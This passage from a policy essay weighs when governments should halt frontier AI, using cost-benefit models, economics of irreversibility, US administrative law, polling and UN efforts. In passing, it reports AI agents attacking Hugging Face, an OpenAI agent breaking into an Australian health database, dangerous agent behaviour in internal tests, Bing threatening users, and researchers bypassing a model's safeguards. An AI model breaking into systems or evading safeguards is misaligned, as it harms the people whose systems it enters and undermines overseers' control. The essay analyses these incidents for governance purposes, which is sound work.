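The left side is the expected loss from leaving the system in use, and the right side is the benefit people lose during the halt. Let *p* be 0.1, *h* 0.01, *L* 1,000 and *B* 0.5, with an assessment of 12 months. A dangerous system would have about an 11 per cent chance of causing the harm in that year, so the expected loss from leaving the system in use is about 11. A 12-month halt is worthwhile because the lost benefits are only 6, but they would rise to 12 if the halt lasted 24 months, which would exceed the expected loss.

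The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Expected cost of leaving the system in use | Longest halt worth its cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 23 months |
| The assessment takes 3 months | 3.0 | 6 months |
| The chance of danger is 1 per cent, not 10 | 1.1 | 2 months |
| The monthly chance of harm is 0.1 per cent, not 1 | 1.2 | 2 months |
| Rivals' systems would cause half the expected harm anyway | 5.7 | 11 months |
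| Officials cannot withdraw the system, and the danger lasts five years | 45.1 | 90 months |

Two people who agree about everything except the monthly chance of harm could reasonably want halts as different as two months and almost two years. Nobody can measure that chance for a frontier AI system, so the model can't settle whether a government should halt, but it can show which disagreements matter. It also shows the effect of an overrun. If a halt planned for 12 months overran in the same proportion as Cambridge's did, it would last 28 months, its cost in the model would be 14, and it would no longer be worth it.

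A halt is not justified just because it is short. If the halt lasts as long as the assessment, shortening both reduces the costs of halting and of not halting in the same proportion, so in this example the chance of danger must still be at least about 5 per cent. Only harm that the halt would prevent counts in its favour. Anthropic's tests suggested that weaker models could do what Fable 5 did for Amazon's researchers. If so, that bypass was a poor reason to take the model offline for even 18 days.

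The benefit *B* depends on what people can use instead. It is smaller for a new model held back while older ones stay available than it was for Japan's reactors.

The least realistic assumption is that both paths end in the same decision. A poor assessor may clear a dangerous system, and then the halt has only postponed the harm. A halt could also improve the assessment if developers help so that they can resume work, or worsen it if officials rush because the public wants the product back.

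### Irreversible choices and the value of learning

Economists have studied a similar choice since the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) asked when to develop land that nobody could later restore. They found that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for waiting, because someone who has already built cannot act on new information. They called the extra value of keeping the choice open "quasi-option value."

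The same reasoning applies to an open-weight model. Suppose that releasing it brings a benefit of 3 this year. Next year it has a 70 per cent chance of bringing a further benefit of 10 and a 30 per cent chance of doing damage of 20. Next year is therefore worth 1 on average, and immediate release is worth 4. Waiting is worth only 1 if the developer learns nothing in the meantime. But if the developer learns from research by next year which kind of model it has, it can release the model only if it is beneficial, and waiting is worth 7. The quasi-option value is 7 minus 1, or 6.

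Immediate release can be better than waiting, even when nobody can undo it. If this year's benefit were 8 instead of 3, immediate release would be worth 9 and would be the better choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress this point in *Quasi-Option Value* against critics who had read the original argument as a general case for preservation.

The prospect of better science also does not always justify precaution now. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) studied harms that build up with exposure, such as those from asbestos or carbon dioxide. It compared two societies facing the same risk, only one of which expects to learn more about it. The society that expects to learn more has a reason to delay sacrifices, because it will later know which ones are worth making. It also has a reason to cut back early, because waiting leaves it more exposed if the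 news is bad.

The second reason outweighs the first only under what Gollier and colleagues call "quite restrictive but plausible" conditions. People's prudence (how much more they save when their future becomes riskier) must exceed twice their aversion to risk. For one standard family of preferences, this means they must be only fairly mildly averse to risk. Someone who says "we will know more in two years, so we must restrict AI now" therefore has to explain why restricting now is better than restricting more precisely later. The risk of an irreversible catastrophe could be a good reason, but a harm that grows slowly and stops when use stops is a much weaker one.

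Governments can also choose something between a full halt and unrestricted use. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each industry decides when to adopt a new technology that might turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster comes, some industries that have adopted the technology cannot stop using it. In the model, the best path is to start with the least dangerous uses and add others as time passes without a disaster. Adoption begins slowly and speeds up only once people are fairly sure the technology is safe.

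Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a technology that improves faster should often spread more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, while a short delay matters little compared with the large benefits still to come. Private companies would adopt it too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. If officials cannot set a separate tax for each industry, banning the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen may help. The EU's early bans on particular uses are somewhat similar, although legislators chose those uses mainly to protect people's rights.

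### When only use reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about a technology's harms over time, however few of them use it. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) replies that people discover some harms only by using the technology, and that this can reverse Acemoglu and Lensman's conclusion.

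Simple numbers illustrate his argument. Suppose a system brings a benefit of 1 a year but has a 30 per cent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 a year. On average, a year of use loses 0.2, so a cautious government would keep the system off the market. But if a year of use shows whether the system is harmful, and the government can then withdraw a harmful system, the second year is worth 0.7 on average. The two years together are worth 0.5, so the government should allow the system in order to learn about it.

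Gans finds that if nobody can withdraw the system, a government that is optimistic about AI should adopt it more slowly than it otherwise would, while a pessimistic government may still want to allow a little use as an experiment. He is considering harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. Learning by use makes no sense for a disaster that a country could not recover from, because the country would learn of the danger too late.

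Fisher and Hanemann had already treated it as an empirical question whether information comes from developing a resource or from studying it undeveloped. An oil company learns whether a field holds oil by drilling, but biologists can study the plants in a forest without cutting it down. They add that even where development is the only way to learn, a small amount of development may be enough.

Evidence of the dangers of frontier AI has come both from testing before release and from use afterwards. OpenAI's agents behaved dangerously in internal tests, before any customer could use them. Amazon's researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards only after its release, despite earlier testing. The Amazon case seems to support Gans, though the researchers might have found the flaw just as easily with early access. A release to a few hundred skilled testers could produce much of the evidence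 that a public release would, and officials could still withdraw the model afterwards.

Even those testers will miss some harms. Gans points out that laboratory tests work best when a product behaves the same way in the laboratory and in the world, as most medicines roughly do. They are worse at predicting how millions of people will change their habits around a product. *Certified Safe* considers models whose behaviour changes after release and concludes that regulators need the power to order a recall. A government that relies on evidence from public use needs that power from the first day, or it may learn about a harm without being able to stop it.

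### Rivals and longer delays

A halt by one country or company may hand the lead to a competitor. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) treats this risk as a deadline. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and could stop for about a year before its closest rival caught up.

Gan asks whether a developer could stay within that limit while keeping the monthly risk of losing control of AI near 1 per cent. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which lasts 18 months at full speed. In the scenario, the last system would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety research. Each halving of the danger takes almost three months even if the developer puts all its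 computing power into safety, so making the system safe enough takes at least 17 months, and the developer has 30 months with the permitted delay.

Gan's developer therefore does safety research first and then follows its original development plan. Computing power quadruples in a year, so a developer that starts a year late can do the same research with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety or for customers. If safety research is just productive enough for this approach to work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of the services they would have had over five years.

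These figures are the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than measurements, and Gan says that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. If it provides much less than the scenario assumes, no plan can meet both limits. Gan also separates two dangers that the simple model above treats as one. Stopping the training of stronger models removes the danger of creating them, but the models already in use remain dangerous for as long as people run them. A halt on training would therefore disrupt customers less than a halt on use, but it would also protect them less.

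Others have proposed much longer delays. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project called for governments to put off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a very different answer by counting deaths from disease and old age during the wait. If people now have 40 years left on average and a safe superintelligence could raise this to 1,400, he calculates, launching it at once would increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 per cent.

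That figure compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for safety research, he finds that a delay is often worthwhile, though usually one of less than ten years. Delay helps least if safety research goes very quickly, because the danger soon passes, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. He tends to favour moving fast until the technology is almost ready and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

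Bostrom deliberately leaves out people who have not been born. Anyone who counts the loss of all future generations will get a vastly larger *L* and accept a much longer wait. His proposal for a late pause also depends on the dangerous moment coming at deployment. That assumption is weak because, as Gan's model shows, a pause cannot prevent harm that happens before it begins, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had not been deployed.

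### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

All these models depend on an estimate of the danger. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI mean little because there are no past cases to check them against. They are right to distrust precise figures, but a government that declines to estimate the danger still has to choose whether to allow the technology by default, and allowing it implies a judgment that the danger is tolerable.

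In 2024, 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that if policymakers want "highly committal policy", the risks behind it should meet a high standard of evidence. They asked for a list of the ways AI could do harm, research on how much risk it adds beyond existing technology, a list of possible policies, and a plan matching policies to circumstances. They also supported incident reporting and monitoring.

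Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) answer in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that requiring strong evidence before regulating can prevent that evidence from ever appearing. Companies hold much of it and publish what suits them. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because a court may later read the documents. If companies had to document dangers, they could no longer protect themselves by not recording them.

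Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They print three such calls without naming the speakers and invite readers to guess which one concerns AI. They add that Bommasani's article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect. The article later carried a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations. The omission was a fault, but it does not refute the argument. The resemblance to the tobacco industry's tactics also proves little, since honest people ask for more evidence when it is scarce.

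In their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they go about it. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban or a limit on what a model may do. But they argue that it is a reason not to postpone registration, risk reports, outside assessments and incident reporting, because these rules produce the missing evidence. A badly chosen threshold does less harm for registration, where it only makes a few companies fill in unnecessary forms, than for a ban, where it could close them.

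They list 15 rules and institutions of this kind. By their count in February 2025, Britain and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government AI institute, while the EU had adopted nine. Outside assessments and security measures can be expensive, so calling these requirements "documentation" understates the burden. Still, large developers already do much of this work, and California now requires several items on the list. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, had earlier vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, saying that regulation must rest on evidence.

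The two sides disagree less than their tone implies. Neither thinks ignorance alone justifies a long halt, and Bommasani's group did not object to gathering evidence. They differ mainly over whether the law should require companies to produce that evidence before anyone has proved a serious risk. Casper and colleagues have the better argument here, because a mistaken reporting rule costs little and is easy to repeal.

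Their distinction is less helpful for a short, narrow halt, which restricts developers but commits a government to much less than a permanent ban does. The standard of evidence could reasonably rise with the length of the restriction. An official might need only a credible warning to stop a dangerous test for a week, but independent findings to stop it for three months and a legislative vote to stop it for a year.

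## Legitimacy: lawful authority, trusted expertise and public consent

A lack of consent can delay a decision as much as a lack of evidence. Some Japanese reactors stayed shut down for years after experts had approved them because local politicians had not agreed to a restart. A government choosing how to begin regulating AI therefore has to consider both whether people will accept its decisions and how soon it can make them.

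### Three tests of legitimacy

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf judged a government's legitimacy by whether the people affected have a say (input legitimacy) and whether its policies work (output legitimacy). Vivien Schmidt added a third test, whether officials follow a fair and open procedure (throughput legitimacy). Both wrote mainly about the European Union.

The table applies the tests to nine decisions. In the first five, an activity went ahead while experts studied or advised on it. In the last four, someone restricted it promptly.

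| Decision | Who had a say | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi 1 permit, 1956 | Nearby residents had none beforehand | Officials withheld their advisers' report | Part of the core melted, without harming Detroit |
| British drug committee, 1964 | Manufacturers agreed to obey it | Its files were secret | Companies complied without a law |
| Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash, 2018 | Passengers had none | The crash estimate stayed inside the FAA | A second crash |
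| British AI institute, 2023 | Ministers founded it without a statute | Developers control its access to models | Developers fixed some flaws |
| EU duties for frontier models, 2024 | Elected legislators passed them | Written powers, with a chance to respond | Too early to judge |
| Recombinant DNA halt, 1974 | Only scientists | Published reasons and a plan for ending it | No known breach |
| Cambridge halt, 1976 | An elected council, then a board of residents | Public hearings | A unanimous law, but little added safety |
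| German reactor closures, 2011 | An elected government, then parliament | Officials skipped a hearing over Biblis | No more risk from those reactors, but more coal pollution |
| Order against Anthropic, 2026 | The administration alone | A secret letter with no appeal | Weaker models could probably do the same things |

The cases do not show that assessing first is more legitimate than restricting promptly, although supporters of assess-first sometimes treat a prompt restriction as arbitrary. Cambridge's elected councillors debated their halt in public, while the unelected commissioners who approved Fermi 1 withheld their advisers' report.

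People exposed to a risk may also find it harder to object than those who are restricted. A company ordered to halt its work usually knows who gave the order and can complain or sue, whereas passengers who boarded a 737 MAX between the two crashes did not know that officials had accepted a risk on their behalf.

A vote in Congress would give a halt on frontier AI much more public consent than a minister's letter could, but it would not make the halt fair. Even a large majority would not fix the vague definition in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, for example. Voters who support a halt just after a disaster may oppose it two years later, which is another reason to make legislators vote again before extending it.

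### What American law requires of a regulator

A US federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has expected clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. An agency that used a general consumer-protection law to stop the training of frontier models would probably lose in court. Congress can halt an activity by statute without compiling evidence or inviting comments, as long as the statute respects constitutional rights such as free speech. A restrict-first policy is therefore on firmer legal ground if Congress imposes it than if an agency does.

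The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets courts overturn arbitrary agency decisions, so an agency has to give reasons that fit its evidence, even when it removes a restriction. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against officials who had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without adequately explaining why. An AI regulator under a new president would likewise have to justify abandoning the previous administration's safety rules.

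Before an agency makes a binding rule, it must normally publish a draft, invite comments and answer the important ones. This often takes a year or more. An agency can skip these steps for "good cause", such as when waiting would be dangerous, but courts interpret the exception narrowly. It might cover a rule suspending one kind of hazardous test for a few weeks, but would be a poor basis for a two-year halt, since officials would have had plenty of time to ask for comments.

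An order against a single company is usually not a rule, so the agency need not consult the public. The company is still entitled to know the case against it and respond, though in an emergency the hearing can follow soon after the order. Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which helps explain how the government could act against Anthropic by letter.

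Courts also review agencies more strictly than they used to. For 40 years, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told them to decide for themselves what the law means. If a statute covered "frontier models" without defining them, a judge could reject the regulator's definition, and developers would have good reason to sue. Congress can avoid much of this risk by expressly authorizing the regulator to define the term within stated limits.

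Even after *Loper Bright*, courts give considerable weight to an agency's technical predictions. The Supreme Court did so in 1983 when it upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumptions about storing nuclear waste. A judge would probably decide independently whether an AI agent fell under the law, but would be slower to reject government testers' finding that it could break out of its enclosure. The regulator would need competent testers and a written record to benefit from this deference.

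### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress used to protect some regulators from political pressure by allowing the president to dismiss their leaders only for causes such as neglect of duty. President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, in March 2025 without such a cause. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld her removal by six votes to three and overruled a 1935 precedent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that an agency that writes binding rules, judges cases or sues companies uses executive power, which belongs to the president.

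On the same day, the Court kept the protection from dismissal for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition". A new AI regulator would have no such tradition. If Congress gave it power to block models, the president could probably dismiss its members at will, even if the statute gave them fixed terms. A body that only tested models and published reports would have a better argument for protection, because it would not enforce anything against companies. But the Court left so little of the 1935 precedent in place that even this body's protection is uncertain.

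The Congressional Research Service lists ways Congress could still limit a president's influence. Congress could require a minimum number of members, called a quorum, before a commission acts. It could also require more than a bare majority, which on a commission balanced between the parties would mean winning over at least one member of the minority party. Either requirement would make the commission slower to act.

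The effect of a quorum rule would depend on whether models needed the commission's approval before release. If they did, a president could freeze all new releases by leaving seats empty. If models could be released unless the commission objected, empty seats would leave it unable to stop a dangerous one. A sensible compromise would let one official order a brief emergency halt but require a bipartisan vote to extend it.

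### Who employs the experts, who pays and who may publish

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies often want regulation because they can turn it against their competitors. A halt on AI could help established companies in this way if it stopped new models but left existing ones on sale, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act apparently would. OpenAI and Anthropic could then keep earning money from their products while smaller rivals could not catch up. A restriction can therefore serve part of the industry, although the industry's critics usually associate capture with weak rules.

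The next table compares four designs for an AI regulator by who controls the experts and their findings.

| Design | Employer of the experts | Source of money | Control over publication | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive agency, as in the FRONTIER Act | A government department | Mainly Congress | Officials answerable to the president | Yes |
| Commission, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The commission | Congress and industry fees | The commissioners | Yes, if Congress grants it |
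| Licensed private verifiers | Private organisations | The developers they check | The developer publishes a redacted copy, and officials see the full report | No |
| Separate investigator, like the National Transportation Safety Board | The investigating body | Congress | The investigators | No |

Voters can hold the president responsible for what an executive agency does. But the president may want the industry to grow quickly or may dislike a particular company. A commission used to offer more protection from such preferences. After *Slaughter*, its main remaining advantage is that several members have to agree, perhaps including some from the opposition. Members who disagree can also publish a dissent, which gives outsiders an early sign of trouble.

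Private verifiers can pay salaries closer to those of AI companies, and the president cannot dismiss them, but they still depend on customers. Legally, they can advise a regulator but cannot make the final decision. In 2025 the Supreme Court accepted a private company's role in running a federal telecommunications fund because a public agency kept control. A law that let a verifier veto a model by itself would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge.

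A separate investigator is the cheapest way to reduce the damage from regulatory capture. It makes the regulator's bias harder to hide after an accident, though it does not remove that bias. Most of its value would come from a legal right to enter companies, question staff and publish its findings without anyone's approval.

A regulator that has to hire from the industry could bar recruits from judging their former employers, require them to sell their shares in those companies, and make them wait before returning to work there. These measures would discourage some good candidates. They matter more for the few people who decide what happens after a bad test result than for the staff who run the tests.

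### When principles should harden into rules

A regulator also has to decide how specific its requirements should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts principles, such as that frontier AI should be safe and secure, with rules, such as that developers must test for dangerous abilities by a set method. Rules are easier to obey and enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to follow the wording without serving its purpose. Principles adapt better but leave companies less certain of what the law requires.

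They recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside parties watch closely how developers apply them, and urgently building the regulator's expertise. The requirements would become more specific over time. This is a kind of assess-first policy with binding duties from the start, and it avoids fixing detailed standards before anyone knows how to meet them.

The advice rests on seven assumptions, which Schuett and colleagues state openly:

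- the risks are poorly understood and change quickly
- many safety practices are new
- developers are best placed to improve those practices
- developers' incentives differ from the public interest
- regulators lack expertise and information
- regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules
- developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires

The list also suggests when to turn a principle into a specific rule. Once testers agree on a method and the regulator understands it, there is little reason to let each company invent its own. Some duties are ready to become rules now. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, a rule that developers must cut off internet access for agents practising cyberattacks would be clearer than a general duty of care, though officials would still have to check that the isolation worked.

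*Slaughter* weakens the case for broad principles in the United States. In 2024 Congress could still hope to entrust them to commissioners whom the president could not easily dismiss. An official whom the president can dismiss at will could use a vague duty to be "safe" against a company that had displeased the president. Broad principles are tolerable where officials can only request a better risk report. Congress should require a specific rule before officials can close a company or prosecute its staff.

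### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a September 2026 survey of American adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64 per cent answered "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). YouGov (2026) and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) report almost the same share for "too quickly". The table gives percentages.

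| Poll | Dates | Too fast or too quickly | About right | Too slow or too slowly | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | 64 | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| YouGov | 29 May to 1 June 2026 | 65 | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| Pew Research Center | 17 to 23 February 2026 | 63 | 19 | 2 | 16 |

The rest of Pew's respondents answered "not sure". The share worried about speed is about the same in all three polls, which suggests the opinion is fairly firm. The party figures are less stable. About two-thirds of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly, but only about half told AP-NORC so a few months later. Trump's campaign against slowing AI may have changed some minds, or the two polls may have reached different people.

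Most Americans also want the government to do more to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026, and 65 per cent said the government had done "too little", rather than "too much" or "about the right amount". In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

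None of these answers shows which design people want. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might support a halt, compulsory audits, higher taxes on data centres or a new agency. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that people wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it completely. Respondents also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China, which would be hard if only the United States slowed down.

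An older poll shows that people can support both approaches. In July 2023 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours caution, had YouGov survey 1,001 voters. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 56 per cent supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 72 per cent preferred to slow development. So at least 28 per cent supported both, but nobody asked them which should come first.

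Voters agree much more on caution than on who should oversee AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a survey of 1,001 registered voters, conducted from 12 to 15 December 2025, in which eight in ten favoured a careful approach. When asked who should oversee AI, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. An expert agency was apparently not among the choices.

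A more useful poll would have people weigh the drawbacks of each order. Pollsters could ask whether companies should be allowed to release new models while a new agency studies the risks, or should have to wait until the agency is ready, even if that took two years. They could then change the delay to three months or ten years and see how many people changed their answer.

### Decisions that cross borders

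Whichever approach a country takes, most of the people affected may live elsewhere. The order against Anthropic cut off customers around the world. On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Australians had no vote on the American rules under which OpenAI operated. Most countries, including rich ones, also lack the expertise to assess the most capable systems themselves (The Standard, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*).

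The United Nations has begun with assessment. In 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity for three years. Its role is scientific rather than regulatory (UN News, 2026), so it cannot inspect a developer or stop a model. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

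The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Ressa said it included only findings with broad scientific consensus (The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026)). That rule makes the report hard to dismiss as one country's opinion, but it delays warnings about new dangers because scientists have not had time to agree on them. The panel can partly make up for this with shorter briefs, such as the one it issued in September on AI agents, which described the attack on Hugging Face. Its next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027 (beSpacific's *UN* (2026)).

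Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that bodies like the UN's AI panel need scientific freedom and political support. The panel has weak support from the United States, whose backing matters most. Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

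On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned trust because governments held their makers accountable (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). He leaves office at the end of December, so others will have to pursue the framework.

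A vote that week showed that governments are divided even about discussing AI. A General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union objected, though EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that several opponents complained about procedure. The vote is therefore weak evidence of how many governments would accept binding limits.

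The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, asks governments to restrict first. It wants an international agreement on forbidden uses and behaviours of AI, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security. Its examples include AI control over nuclear launches and the uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, but it leaves the exact limits to scientists and diplomats. Leaving the limits open made the call easier to sign and postponed the hardest part of the negotiation.

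By early December governments had announced no such agreement. The campaign's examples of red lines include weapons that kill without meaningful human control, which diplomats have discussed for over a decade. Talks in Geneva ended on 21 November with a decision to spend two more years on a possible accord, without a commitment to binding limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Governments are very unlikely to agree on the much wider list of red lines before the end of the year.

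American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so a deal between the US and Chinese governments could restrain most frontier development without other countries' agreement. It would probably be quicker to negotiate than a UN treaty and easier to enforce. But more than 190 other countries would have to live with limits, or with risks, that they had no part in choosing.
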